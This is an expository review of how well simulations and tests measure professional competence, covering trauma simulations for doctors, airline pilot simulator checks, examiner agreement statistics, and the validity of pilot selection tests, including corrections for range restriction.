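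The team's response-process evidence can't show which explanation is right. In the computer logs, doctors ordered tests in 82% of cases and gave treatment in 65%, so they evidently weren't clicking at random. In interviews, one doctor said the thinking was the same as in real life, while another described learning to play the game and making decisions at the same time. The second comment suggests construct-irrelevant variance, because skill with the controls could affect the score.

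If larger studies confirm that ability carries over better than willingness, examiners could use a simulator to identify doctors who can't recognise a severe injury, but not to predict how many patients doctors will transfer. A simple percentage of correct decisions would mix ability with willingness, and the 84% in the simulation would falsely reassure a hospital. Teaching doctors to recognise severe injuries won't help much if they already recognise them and keep the patients anyway.

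The same caution would apply to other decisions that depend on willingness, such as calling a senior colleague at night or stopping an operation that is going badly. In an exam, the candidate can usually guess what the examiner wants and loses nothing by doing it. Mohan and colleagues reasonably conclude that their simulation can help in designing and testing ways to improve diagnosis but can't yet replace assessment at work.

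### Pilots who know what is coming

A pilot in a simulator always knows that the aircraft isn't real, but an investigator can hide what is about to happen. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and the airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams did this in a 2013 study, summarised in *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015). They put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots through emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator. All 18 responded correctly when the emergencies looked as they did in training, but the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways.

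Casner's team did not report checking how surprised the pilots were, but Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) did, in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. They gave 20 airline pilots the same aerodynamic stall twice, once with warning and once without, in varying order. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. Before the unexpected stall, the investigators told the pilots that they were starting a separate experiment on spatial disorientation, and they asked them to rate their motion sickness just as the stall began.

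Sixteen of the 20 pilots correctly began by pushing the nose down without large roll or rudder inputs when they expected the stall, but only six did when it surprised them. On the four scored criteria, 14 pilots did worse when surprised, six did equally well and none did better. All of them still recovered safely.

Fear doesn't seem to explain the difference. The pilots' surprise ratings rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their anxiety ratings rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, which could have been chance, and their heart rates went up by about the same amount both times. Some pilots said that believing a new phase of the experiment had begun took them out of "performance mode". This suggests that people prepare mentally for a test, and that an announced test measures them in that state.

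The size of the effect is less certain. The sickness question made the pilots look away from the instruments, so distraction probably accounts for some of the effect. The pilots had also practised the recovery only briefly, and Landman and colleagues accept that thorough training might make the skill resistant to surprise.

*Training for Startle* (Jackman, 2017) describes another experiment, which suggests that pilots can improve with training. Mike Gillen, a United Airlines captain, tested 40 two-pilot crews from a major American airline. Some faced iced-over speed sensors at high altitude, and others a landing-gear warning while short of fuel. On a five-point scale where 3 met the standard for an airline pilot's licence, the 19 crews without special training averaged about 2.6. The 21 crews who had first had a briefing and an hour's practice averaged about 3.7. Part of that gain may be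 because crews who had just practised for startling events were likely to expect one.

The Dutch aerospace centre NLR tested a similar course on 40 KLM pilots for the European regulator. In NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), pilots who used the technique collected information better after an unexpected event. If handling surprise is a skill that pilots can learn, a check made up of manoeuvres they know in advance suffers from construct underrepresentation, because it leaves out a skill they need in an emergency.

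Surprise has not clearly harmed performance in every experiment. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots press a button in response to spoken numbers while flying eight scenarios. The pilots responded more slowly the more startled they felt, meaning jolted by something sudden or threatening. How surprised they felt, meaning how unexpected and hard to explain they found an event, made no clear difference. However, the button task measured how much attention pilots had to spare, while Landman and colleagues examined whether pilots chose the right first action.

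Pilots' expectations can also make a simulator test too easy. Aviation Week's *Handling Surprises In The Real World, Part 2* notes that pilots taking off in a simulator quickly interpret the slightest abnormality as an engine failure, because that is what examiners usually give them. In American incident records, more than 96% of take-offs abandoned at high speed had causes other than engine failure. A fast, correct response to a simulated engine failure may therefore show only that the pilot expected one.

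### Watching crews without penalty

Airlines can't observe pilots in the cockpit covertly, but they can remove the reason to act differently when watched. In a line operations safety audit, a trained observer sits behind the pilots on ordinary flights and notes the hazards they meet, the errors they make and how they deal with both. Pilots can't fail the audit, as they can the annual line check. Crews can refuse the observer, the notes don't identify them, and the airline promises not to punish anyone for what the observer sees.

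These audits fall between an announced exam and an incognito visit. Pilots know they are being watched, but they have less to lose by working as they normally do, so an observer is more likely to see habits such as rushing a checklist. The anonymity that encourages honesty also prevents anyone from matching the notes to the same pilot's simulator scores. An airline can compare its crews' average behavior in the two settings, but it cannot tell whether the best pilots in the simulator are also the best in the air. Like line checks, the audits cover almost only routine flying.

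### Anxiety and playing to the checklist

Being watched can also make people do worse. A trainee whose hands shake in front of an examiner may be steady with patients, and if some candidates suffer from nerves more than others, the exam will rank them wrongly. The Dutch doctors did more in the exam, but their licences didn't depend on it. The pilots tested by Landman and colleagues were calmer than average by temperament. Neither study is much evidence of how an anxious candidate would perform in a licensing exam.

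Whether anxiety makes a score less valid depends on what the score is for. In a test of routine consultations, anxiety is mostly a source of error. A pilot with a failed engine is likely to be frightened, so a simulator check that causes some anxiety may be closer to the real task. However, fear of an examiner and fear of a crash could affect people differently.

Candidates can also tailor their actions to a checklist, as some OSCE students did when they expected one. The Dutch doctors' superfluous actions look like the same habit, even though Rethans and colleagues had told them that quality mattered more than quantity, which didn't count. A realistic time limit would discourage this, because needless questions would leave less time for the necessary ones.

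### Does the simulation have to feel real?

Some educators would argue that realism matters less than engagement, so a crude simulation will do if it absorbs people in the right task. Some evidence supports this. The FLS exam, which uses plastic pegs, predicted surgeons' operating performance at least as well as a virtual-reality simulator did. In *Influence of using simulated or real patients on undergraduate medical students*, students learned to talk with surgical patients equally well from actors and from real patients, although the study measured learning rather than how people behave in a test.

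But engagement didn't ensure realistic behavior in the trauma simulation. Of the doctors who completed a questionnaire, 89% said they had been absorbed in it, and most of those interviewed found it realistic, yet the doctors' decisions about transfers were nothing like those they made at work. Physical realism didn't ensure realistic behavior in the stall experiment either. The pilots flew the same simulator both times and did much worse when they didn't know what was coming.

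A simulation probably has to reproduce whatever drives the behaviour it is meant to measure. A test of how precisely someone moves an instrument may need little more than the instrument and a single-lens picture. To test when doctors decide to transfer a patient, a simulation has to reproduce influences such as the rarity of severe injuries and the trouble of arranging a transfer, which are much harder to imitate. If severe injuries were as rare in the trauma simulation as in practice, each doctor would have to see about 850 injured patients to see 13 severe cases, which would take about 37 hours at the pace the doctors worked.

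## What does passing an airline simulator check show?

A simulator lets an airline test its pilots on emergencies they may never face in their careers. Passing shows that a qualified examiner thought the pilot handled a selection of these emergencies acceptably on one day. Airlines and regulators act as if it also shows that the pilot will fly safely until the next check. Researchers have mixed evidence on whether examiners grade consistently, and very little on whether the grades predict how well pilots fly real aircraft.

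### What happens in the check

The British check, which includes engine failures and instrument approaches, is normally required every six months. The American rule for airline captains, reproduced in LegalFix's *§ 121.441*, requires a check in the right type of aircraft within the past 12 months, and either another check or an approved simulator course within the past six. A captain may therefore take only one check a year. At smaller carriers, eCFR's *§ 135.297 Pilot in command* (July 2026 text) requires captains who fly on instruments to take an instrument check every six months, given by the regulator or an authorized check pilot. Check pilots usually work for the airline whose pilots they examine.

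An American pilot who fails the check may not fly for the airline until they pass. But the examiner may give extra training during the check and let the pilot repeat the manoeuvres that went wrong. This is a sensible way to keep pilots safe, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a pilot who needed coaching may have the same pass on record as one who got everything right first time.

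### A faithful simulator can still give a misleading score

Regulators also test the simulator itself. Full flight simulators have four levels, A to D. A level D simulator moves in every direction and gives the crew a wide view of the outside world. The operator runs a long list of tests on each simulator and compares the results with data from the real aircraft. For example, the simulated aircraft should stall within about three knots of the real one's stall speed. Pilots then fly the simulator to check that it handles properly, and the regulator regularly checks that it still does.

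Simulator qualification doesn't involve a candidate or a score. It addresses one threat to validity, which is that pilots could score well using the wrong skills if the simulator handled incorrectly. But whether a pilot who does well in the simulator will also do well in the aircraft depends on which emergencies the examiner chooses, whether the pilot expects them, and how the examiner grades the result.

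In 1975, the FAA, the American aviation regulator, took up the questions of what simulator hardware should be able to do and how to redesign training around increasingly complex human factors. At the industry's urging, it started with the hardware, and it completed its Advanced Simulation Program in 1980. It introduced its main alternative to the traditional check ten years later.

### Manoeuvres, simulated flights and competencies

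A traditional check covers a list of manoeuvres set by the regulator, and the examiner decides whether the pilot flew each one to the standard. The FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (1990) created a voluntary alternative, known as AQP. Participating airlines analyse the pilot's job in detail and base their training and tests on that analysis. According to the FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2005), they may then propose to depart from traditional practice in what, how, when and where they test, but they must collect data that let the regulator monitor the results.

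AQP's characteristic test is the line operational evaluation, in which a crew flies a simulated airline flight with planned problems. Examiners grade how the crew handles the aircraft and how its members work together, which the industry calls crew resource management (CRM).

Evidence-based training (EBT) goes further and grades general competencies. ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, published an EBT manual in 2013 with eight competencies: following procedures, communication, flying with automation, flying manually, leadership and teamwork, problem solving, situation awareness and workload management. EASA, the European Union's regulator, added a ninth, application of knowledge, as its *Appendix to Opinion No 08/2019 (A)* (2019) explains.

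The examiner grades each competency from 1 to 5, based on how well, how often and how fully the pilot showed the behaviours associated with it, and whether the outcome was safe. A 1 means that the pilot is not competent and may not fly passengers until retrained. A 2 is the minimum acceptable grade and can lead to extra training. UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(1) Evidence-based training* tells instructors not to use the behaviours as a checklist, which should make candidates less likely to display listed behaviours just to earn a better grade.

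| | Traditional check | AQP | EBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the pilot does | Flies listed manoeuvres | Flies separate manoeuvres and a simulated airline flight | Flies an evaluated scenario, then trains on manoeuvres and further scenarios |
| What the examiner grades | Each manoeuvre | Each group of events, and often specific behaviours | Nine competencies (in the EASA version) |
| Where the content comes from | The regulator's list | The airline's analysis of the job | Accident and operational data, and the airline's own training data |
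| Status | Still available in the US and Europe | Voluntary in the US | Voluntary in the EU and UK, with the regulator's approval |

All three were in use in 2025 and 2026. Many large American airlines have used AQP for decades, and the FAA's *AQP Reference Library* lists a circular last revised in 2017 as its guidance. EASA issued detailed guidance on EBT after European law changed in 2020, and was still helping regulators manage the move when it published *Oversight guidance for the transition to EBT Implementation (Baseline)* (2025). Before moving fully to EBT, an airline must use a mixture of old and new methods, including two years of a programme to check that its instructors grade alike.

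"Evidence-based" refers mainly to the choice of what to train. Designers used accident reports and flight data to decide which situations pilots should practise. In Messick's terms this is content evidence, and it is a good reason to prefer EBT's scenarios to a list of manoeuvres that has changed little in decades. This evidence doesn't show that a pilot graded 4 flies better than one graded 3.

Realistic flights also make generalization harder to establish. Doctors' performance varies so much from case to case that an OSCE needs ten or more stations, whereas a crew may fly only one or two full scenarios at each evaluation. Each pilot's grade also depends partly on the other pilot, who may catch or cause mistakes.

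Some evidence suggests that simulated flights and separate manoeuvres measure different things. *Evaluation of Aircraft Pilot Team Performance* tested 70 pilots from two fleets on both. The fleets' results were equivalent on the manoeuvres but differed on the simulated flight. Perhaps one fleet's crews worked together better, though the fleets may also have faced different scenarios or examiners.

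### Do examiners agree?

*As Assessment of Instructor/Evaluator's Inter-rater Reliability*, by Goldsmith, Johnson and colleagues, reports an early test of AQP grading in which 28 evaluators from one airline watched the same 25-minute video of a crew in a simulator. In the video, an engine failed just after the crew could no longer stop. The crew then abandoned one landing and made another approach with little fuel. The evaluators marked 29 actions as performed or not performed, and the people who had written the criteria supplied the correct answers.

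The average correlation between two evaluators was only 0.38. The evaluators gave the correct answer 79.6% of the time, but the crew had performed 23 of the 29 actions, so an evaluator who ticked every box without watching would have been correct 79.3% of the time.

The evaluators missed 17% of the actions the crew had performed and credited it with 32% of the actions it had omitted. Goldsmith and colleagues suggest that evaluators were used to the old form, on which they wrote something down only when a pilot fell below standard and a blank meant acceptable performance.

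Evaluators who watched the same video also disagreed about the central emergency, an engine failure. Only 54% gave the crew credit for handling it, although the reference answer was that the crew had handled it properly. Overall grades for that part of the flight ranged from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 4 (above average).

Some of the disagreement came from the grading form. The evaluators were using it for the first time, several misunderstood its two-point scale, and nobody had yet trained them on what each criterion meant. But each evaluator's overall grades mostly matched their own detailed marks, with correlations of 0.74, 0.40 and 0.76 for the three parts of the flight. Goldsmith and colleagues took this as a sign that the evaluators really disagreed about how well the crew had flown. The evaluators also had an easier task than in a real check, because they didn't have to run the simulator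 while they watched.

Agreement was also uneven among very experienced examiners at a European airline. In *Interrater Reliability at the Top End*, Gontar and Hörmann (2015) had 37 of them watch videos of four crews and rate their non-technical skills, such as decision-making and cooperation. The examiners agreed most about outstanding pilots, and they agreed less about who should pass than about grades on the finer scales. Gontar and Hörmann concluded that airlines should not base a pass or fail decision on these ratings alone.

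IFALPA (2017), the international pilots' federation, objects more strongly. It argues that experts can't yet grade such skills objectively, and would replace numerical grades with discussion and broad descriptions. IFALPA is partly right, but it assumes that technical grades are more trustworthy, and the evidence on that is mixed. In a table in George Mason University's *Scientific Evaluation of Aircrew Performance*, agreement between trained evaluators is 0.86 for crew resource management and 0.85 for technical performance. Goldsmith's evaluators also disagreed about the engine failure, which was a technical task.

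How well examiners agree may depend less on whether a skill is technical than on whether they are judging specific responses or general qualities. In *The reliability of instructor evaluations of crew performance*, Brannick, Prince and Salas had two trained instructors rate 45 helicopter crews in a simulator. The instructors agreed well about how crews responded to particular events, such as icing, but poorly about general qualities, such as decision-making across the whole flight. EBT may have the same problem, because its grades summarise general qualities over a whole evaluation.

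### How agreement can be high when grades mean little

The George Mason figures are much higher than Goldsmith's 0.38 partly because they are a different statistic, the agreement index *r*<sub>wg</sub>. This index is 1 − *s*²/*σ*², where *s*² is the variance of examiners' grades for the same performance and *σ*² is the variance they would produce by picking grades at random from the whole scale. On a scale with *A* points, *σ*² = (*A*² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale.

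Suppose examiners ignore the pilot and toss a coin to choose between a 3 and a 4. The variance of their grades is 0.25, so the agreement index is 1 − 0.25/2, or about 0.88, on a five-point scale and 0.80 on a four-point scale. The expected correlation between any two examiners is zero, because the grades contain no information about who flew well. So an index of 0.86 shows that examiners give similar grades, but not that they can tell stronger pilots from weaker ones. In the study of 70 pilots, trained evaluators averaged 0.80 on the index and only 0.54 on the correlation.

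Airlines use a narrow part of the scale. Ramsdale, Lintott and colleagues (2024), in *Standardised metrics and methods for instructor concordance assurance*, a guide written for EASA, show one operator's EBT grades for captains, nearly all of which are 3s and 4s. Even if every 1 and 2 across the nine competencies had gone to a different captain, only about 4% of evaluations would have included one.

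Instructors are much more willing to find fault when they rate videos. *EATS Data* (Halldale, 2025) reports an analysis of 2,662 instructor ratings of standard videos, which Frank Steiner of the training company conavitra presented at a 2025 conference. When the operator's reference grades included a 1 or 2, 67.7% of instructors gave at least one grade that low. When the reference grades included neither, 28.2% of instructors still did.

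That false-alarm rate is about seven times the share of real evaluations at Ramsdale's operator that could have included a low grade. The comparison is rough, because the data come from different operators and the videos were chosen to test instructors. But instructors may apply a different threshold when the pilot is a colleague who would lose work over a low grade, just as doctors did when transferring a patient had no consequences for them. A company therefore can't learn how its examiners grade in real evaluations from training videos alone.

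Grades can also reflect the examiners' standards for each competency. At the same operator, captains got a 4 for leadership and teamwork 67% of the time, but only 19% of the time for manual flying. The captains may be better at leadership and teamwork than at manual flying, or instructors may grade manual flying more strictly because they can see on the instruments when a pilot drifts off speed or height.

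With grading this narrow, small differences between examiners could decide who gets a 2. Roth, Mavin and Munro point out in *Good reasons for high variance (low interrater reliability) in performance assessment* (2014) that weaker pilots could pass and stronger ones fail when grading varies.

### What rater training changes

Training helps examiners agree. Xie's *Assessing and Improving Inter-Rater and Referent-Rater Agreement of Pilot Performance Evaluation* tested a workshop in a controlled experiment with 29 flight instructors at Purdue University. Afterwards, the instructors who took it agreed significantly more with one another and with reference grades.

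Baker (2002), in *CRM Assessment*, reviewed research on several kinds of instructor training and found that frame-of-reference training was the most effective single method. Instructors see examples of different levels of performance, practise grading them, and learn how their grades compare with those of experts. For each part of a simulated flight, Baker recommends at least three practice videos, showing excellent, average and poor performance.

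*Gold Standards Training and Evaluator Calibration of Pilot School Check Instructors* (Cairns, 2021) shows why the variety matters. Ten check instructors at an American university graded videos before and after training, with mixed results. The experts' reference grades for the 33 tasks averaged 3.97 on a five-point scale, with so little spread that at least 28 of them must have been 4s. After training, one instructor gave every task a 4, and so must have matched the experts on at least 28 tasks, or about 85%, without distinguishing good flying from bad.

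Airlines have a similar difficulty with low grades, because instructors give too few 1s and 2s to check directly for bias. Ramsdale and colleagues advise large operators to compare how often each instructor gives a 3 or a 4 instead. They reason that an instructor who is strict or lenient with these grades will be so across the scale. In one example, an instructor gave a 4 for procedures to about 34% of pilots, against a group median of 73%. This comparison is a reasonable start, but an instructor who gives few 4s may still hesitate to stop a colleague from flying. Ramsdale and colleagues also recommend having instructors grade a recorded session against a standard agreed by five to ten experienced colleagues, and watching each instructor run a real evaluation once a year.

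Examiners can agree with each other and still grade incorrectly. The UK CAA's *GM2 ORO.FC.231(d)(2) Evidence-based training* warns that a group of instructors may all grade too high or too low. Its remedy is to compare evidence-based training grades with the criteria for the traditional licence check. This keeps the standard from drifting, but it assumes that the traditional standard is right.

### Does simulator practice carry over to the aircraft?

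Researchers measure how much simulator training reduces the training needed in the aircraft using the transfer effectiveness ratio, the number of aircraft hours saved per simulator hour. If trainees normally need 10 hours in the aircraft to learn a task, but only seven after five hours in a simulator, the ratio is (10 − 7)/5, or 0.6. At that ratio, the simulator saves money if an hour in it costs less than 60% as much as an hour in the aircraft.

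The ratio usually falls as simulator time increases. If five more simulator hours cut the aircraft time only from seven hours to six, the ratio is 0.4 for all ten simulator hours but only 0.2 for the extra five. An airline therefore can't work out how much simulator time to buy from one published ratio. Experienced airline pilots may have no aircraft hours left to save, because they can learn to fly a new type entirely in a simulator before they carry passengers under supervision.

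There is good evidence overall that simulator training transfers to the aircraft. Robert Hays and colleagues pooled 26 experiments in 1992 and found that, for jets, training in both a simulator and an aircraft consistently gave better results than training in the aircraft alone. The evidence that simulator motion improves training is weaker. Hays and colleagues found that motion added no benefit for jet training. A 2012 meta-analysis by Joost de Winter and colleagues found an overall benefit, but mainly for people new to flying, and many of the experiments tested participants afterwards in a moving simulator instead of an aircraft.

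A simulator might still need motion for a check, even if pilots learn equally well without it. A pilot who normally notices an engine failure by the sideways lurch may react more slowly in a simulator that doesn't move, and an examiner would underrate them. As in surgery, successful transfer also doesn't validate the grades, because practice can make every pilot safer even if the scores don't show which pilots are safest.

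### Why accidents can't validate the check

Fatal accidents are far too rare to show whether pilots who do well on a simulator check have fewer accidents, which is the obvious criterion for a safety check. If there is one fatal accident for every five million flights, a pilot who makes 12,000 flights in a career has about a 0.24% chance of being in one (12,000 divided by 5,000,000), so about 998 of every 1,000 such pilots would finish their careers without one, whatever their grades.

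Pooling data from many pilots doesn't help enough. Suppose the lower-graded half of captains had twice the accident risk of the other half. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, investigators would need about 68 fatal accidents, which at the same rate would take 340 million flights. The world's airlines make roughly 40 million flights a year, so investigators would have to grade every captain in the world on one scale and track their accidents for more than eight years. Many of the accidents would also have causes that no pilot could have prevented.

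The captain of Colgan Air Flight 3407, which crashed near Buffalo in 2009 and killed 50 people, had failed several earlier flight tests. That is a good reason for airlines to look at applicants' records, but one accident can't show how well failed tests predict crashes. That would also require counting the pilots with similar records who never crashed.

The pass-fail rule is even harder to test, because airlines don't let pilots who have failed carry passengers. The rule may prevent accidents by keeping those pilots on the ground, in which case those pilots would never appear in the accident data.

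### Flight data and line checks

The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) recognised this problem when it discussed how to evaluate crew training. It recommended combining several measures, including incidents, attitudes and ratings of crews, but noted that researchers would then have to show that these measures were valid.

Recorded flight data are the most promising substitute for accidents as an outcome measure. Many airlines routinely analyse them for events such as fast approaches and late touchdowns. In *A Guide to the Evaluation Aspects of Entering AQP*, Johnson and Goldsmith call this analysis an important step towards measuring outcomes and technical flying automatically, but they think it will never replace an expert observer for judging how a crew thinks and behaves. For example, the data can show that an approach was unstable, but not whether the other pilot spoke up about it.

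Flight data solve the problem of rarity. Suppose a pilot makes 250 landings a year, 3% of approaches are unstable on average, and pilots' true rates have a standard deviation of one percentage point. Chance would still produce about half the variation between pilots in one year's counts, giving a reliability of about 0.46. Three years of data would raise it to about 0.72, which is enough to test whether simulator grades predict stable approaches. Investigators would have to allow for difficult airports, bad weather, and which pilot was flying.

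Line checks cover more of what the crew does. American captains, like British pilots, must pass one every year (*14 C.F.R. § 121.440*). But the flights are usually uneventful, and if nearly everyone passes, passing doesn't distinguish good pilots from adequate ones. Johnson and Goldsmith found that when a scale had two acceptable grades and only one unacceptable one, examiners graded nearly every performance as acceptable.

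It is still largely unknown whether simulator grades predict either measure. The studies of examiner agreement compare examiners with one another or with reference grades, and don't track how the pilots later fly in service. Privacy is one obstacle, because the AQP databases that Johnson and Goldsmith describe hold results without pilots' names, and airlines commonly remove names from flight data too. With such records, an airline can see whether a fleet's grades and its approaches improved in the same year, but not whether the pilots with the best grades fly the best approaches.

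An independent body could avoid this problem by holding the key to coded records. It could compare each pilot's simulator grades with the next three years of flight data, and with line checks by examiners who hadn't seen the grades. The range of ability would still be narrow, because airlines hire from pilots who have already passed many tests. Almost all the results would also come from normal flying, so the simulator would remain nearly the only source of evidence on how pilots handle an engine failure at take-off.

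## Do simulator tests predict which trainee pilots succeed?

Airlines rarely link a pilot's simulator grades to later flying, but air forces and flight schools can easily compare applicants' test scores with how they did in training. Everyone takes the same tests before the course starts, and the school records who finishes. One study can follow hundreds or thousands of trainees, while the studies that compared surgeons' videos with their patients' complications followed 10 to 25 surgeons.

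### Ability tests and work samples

Schools give applicants several kinds of test. Ability tests measure general skills, such as reasoning with numbers or mentally rotating shapes. Psychomotor tests measure coordination, such as following a moving target with a joystick. In a work-sample test, the applicant does a small piece of the job or something close to it, often on a simple simulator. Work samples are awkward to design for pilots because many applicants have never flown. Of 37,506 applicants to the US Air Force, 53% had no flying experience, so the Air Force needs tasks that a beginner can attempt.

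The Air Force has used its Pilot Candidate Selection Method since 1993. It scores each applicant from 1 to 99 based on a written test, a set of computer tests and the number of hours the applicant has already flown. The written test covers instrument reading, table reading, aviation knowledge and mathematics. In the computer tests, applicants track targets with a joystick and rudder pedals and use landmarks to work out where a drone is.

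Trent and Aguilar (2020), in *Validation of the Pilot Candidate Selection Method (PCSM)*, compared the scores of 888 trainees with whether they completed the first main phase of training. 738 of them did, and the correlation between score and completion was 0.39. A correlation with a pass-fail outcome can't reach 1, so this is stronger than it looks. If scores are normally distributed and five in six trainees pass, even a test on which everyone who later failed scored below everyone who later passed would have a correlation of only about 0.67. If pass and fail are two sides of a cutoff on a continuous scale of training performance, a correlation of 0.39 with the pass-fail result corresponds to about 0.58 with that scale.

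The failure rates are easier to interpret. Among 6,911 trainees between 2007 and 2018, 17% failed. The rate was 63% for those who had scored below 10, and 2.3% for those who had scored 90 or more. The Air Force now normally requires a score of at least 10, so these records show how people below the cut score perform when admitted, which few exam boards ever see. More than a third of them passed, though people admitted with such low scores may have had other strengths that persuaded someone to admit them.

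The parts of the battery that most resemble flying contributed very little. Removing the joystick and rudder tests lowered the battery's correlation with completion only from 0.39 to 0.38. Individually, those tests correlated with completion at 0.19 to 0.24, compared with 0.37 for the written test. Trent and Aguilar still judged the full battery slightly better, partly because dropping the joystick slightly widened the gap in scores between racial groups. However, men outscored women by 1.5 standard deviations on one joystick task, which is a very large gap given how little the joystick and rudder tests improve the prediction.

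Testing people on several tasks at once may matter more for predicting flying performance than giving them a joystick. Trent and Aguilar describe an experiment by Barron and Rose (2017), in which scores on memory, arithmetic and monitoring tasks did not predict flying performance when people did the tasks one at a time (correlations of 0.00 to 0.03). Scores from two minutes of doing all the tasks together did predict it (0.19 to 0.21). In the Air Force's newer data, a similar test correlated at 0.19 with daily flying grades. But it barely correlated with completing the course (0.07), and adding it to the existing score did not improve the prediction.

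### A Norwegian university and Lufthansa

The Arctic University of Norway trains commercial pilots and admits about 9% of applicants. It screens them on school grades, then gives them paper tests of general ability, 11 computer tests and an interview. *Predicting Commercial Pilot Training Performance*, by Martinussen, Lang-Ree and colleagues, followed 188 students admitted over ten years.

The combined test score correlated at 0.27 to 0.38 with marks in aviation theory. Students with higher scores also tended to need fewer extra flying hours (a correlation of −0.22). The computer tests predicted extra hours, but the paper tests did not. Interviewers' ratings predicted marks but not extra hours, even though a pilot sat on the interview panel. A school that judged its interviews only by exam results would therefore overestimate how well they identify people who can fly.

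The Norwegian Air Force uses the same tests. The correlation between total score and passing training was 0.26 in one study of 108 people and 0.15 in another of 207, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Martinussen and colleagues also summarise a study of about 400 Lufthansa applicants. None of 11 ability and knowledge tests correlated above 0.14 with passing training, and the best combination of tests reached 0.19. Even 0.19 may overstate how well the tests predict success, because if the combination used all 11, then 11 sets of random numbers would be expected to reach about 0.16 in a group that size. The study then corrected the 0.19 for selection and for the pass-fail outcome, which raised it to 0.55.

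### Pooling the studies

Researchers have pooled studies of pilot selection several times. The table gives the average correlations as Martinussen and colleagues report them, before any correction.

| Review | Evidence | Average correlations for different types of test |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter and Burke (1994) | 68 studies from 1940 to 1990 | −0.10 to 0.34 |
| Martinussen (1996) | Partly the same studies | 0.13 to 0.31 |
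| ALMamari and Traynor (2019) | 118 samples, of which 93 were military | 0.10 (controlled attention) to 0.34 (work samples) |
| ALMamari and Traynor (2020) | 32 samples, all for the US Air Force's officer test | 0.00 (word knowledge) to 0.17 (instrument comprehension and scale reading) |

In both older reviews, work samples and combined scores predict best, followed by tests of specific mental abilities, coordination and aviation knowledge. General intelligence, school grades, age and personality predict least. This is good evidence that simulator-like tests can predict training success, but the average of 0.34 is for work samples used alone. It doesn't show that they add much to a battery that already has good written tests.

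Results also vary widely between the studies behind these averages. The pilot section of the Air Force's officer test, which supplies the written part of the selection score, averaged 0.17 across the studies in the 2020 review. Trent and Aguilar found 0.37, and with 888 trainees the true figure for their group was probably between 0.31 and 0.43. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, so the result must depend on things like who had already been screened out and how the school measured success. *Multiple Test Batteries as Predictors for Pilot Performance*, a thesis version of the 2019 review, found that correlations for several types of test depended on how many tests were in the battery, how regularly schools used it, and whether the outcome was pass-fail or a finer grade. The year of publication and the organisation made no significant difference.

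### Correcting for applicants who were turned away

All these correlations come from people who got in. A school wants to know how well the test works among everyone who applies, but it can't observe how rejected applicants would have done. If it admitted people partly on the test, range restriction weakens the correlation, because their scores are closer together than the applicants' were. The standard correction works like the adjustment for the laparoscopic surgery exam, but it goes from a narrower group to a wider one:

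*R* = *kr*/√(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²)

Here *r* is the correlation among those admitted, *k* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the admitted group, and *R* is the estimated correlation among all applicants. If *r* is 0.25 and *k* is 1.5, then *kr* is 0.375, the square root is about 1.04, and *R* is about 0.36. A school that admitted the top 63% of applicants on a normally distributed test would have a *k* of 1.5.

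The formula assumes that the school selected people on this test, that performance rises with scores in a straight line, and that it varies equally around that line at every score. The school can check the last two assumptions only among the people it admitted. The correction therefore extends the line to low scores, where there are usually no performance data. The Air Force's data on low scorers are a rare exception.

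The result is also very sensitive to *k*. In Norway, the correction changed the correlation with extra flying hours from −0.22 to −0.33, which implies a *k* of about 1.55. If the university had taken the top 9% on the tests, *k* would have been about 2.5 and the corrected correlation about −0.49. In the Lufthansa study, correcting for range restriction alone would require a *k* of about 3.4 to raise the correlation from 0.19 to 0.55, but part of that increase came from the correction for the pass-fail outcome.

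Corrections can differ considerably even within a single report. Trent and Aguilar's corrections raised the written test's correlation with completing training from 0.37 to 0.40, but raised its correlation with daily flying grades from 0.31 to 0.47. In the simple formula, those changes correspond to *k* values of 1.1 and 1.6. The values needn't match, because their method takes several scores into account at once and the two analyses covered different numbers of trainees. Still, reporting only the 0.47 would make the test look much better than reporting only the 0.31.

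### Have researchers corrected too much?

In 2022 the psychologist Paul Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had been overcorrecting for decades. They criticized a famous 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter of how well various tests predict performance in all kinds of jobs. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) set out the argument for a wider audience in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*. They accept the formula but object to how researchers chose *k*.

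A study can test applicants and wait to see how they perform, or it can test people who already have the job. Normally only the first kind shows how widely applicants' scores vary, so researchers took *k* from those studies and applied it to both kinds. But about 80% of the studies tested existing employees, whom employers had usually hired on some other basis. Suppose an employer hires the top tenth of applicants on an interview that correlates at 0.5 with the test. The spread of test scores then shrinks by only about 11%, so *k* is 1.12. An observed correlation of 0.25 should be corrected to about 0.28, but a *k* of 1.5 would overcorrect it to 0.36.

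Sackett and colleagues used newer data for some tests and made fewer corrections, which lowered the estimate for general mental ability from 0.51 to 0.31 and for work samples from 0.54 to 0.33. Structured interviews had the highest estimate, at 0.42.

Oh, Le and Roth (2023) objected almost at once, in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation Against Correcting*, that in some settings scores would be heavily restricted even among existing employees. Sackett's team answered in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023) that such settings are uncommon, and that the team favours correcting whenever the necessary information is available. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) replied in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that missing information about restriction doesn't mean scores were unrestricted. They would estimate the spread of applicants'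 scores from national norms, reduced by about 10% because people who apply for the same job resemble one another.

Both sides also cite older reviews that compared the two kinds of study. Oh and colleagues say that these reviews found similar correlations in both. Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out in *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* that one of the reviews separated out the studies in which employers used the test to choose people. Correlations for ability tests averaged 0.26 in those studies, 0.30 where applicants took the test but employers ignored the scores, and 0.34 among existing employees. One would expect this pattern if using a test to choose people restricts the range of scores.

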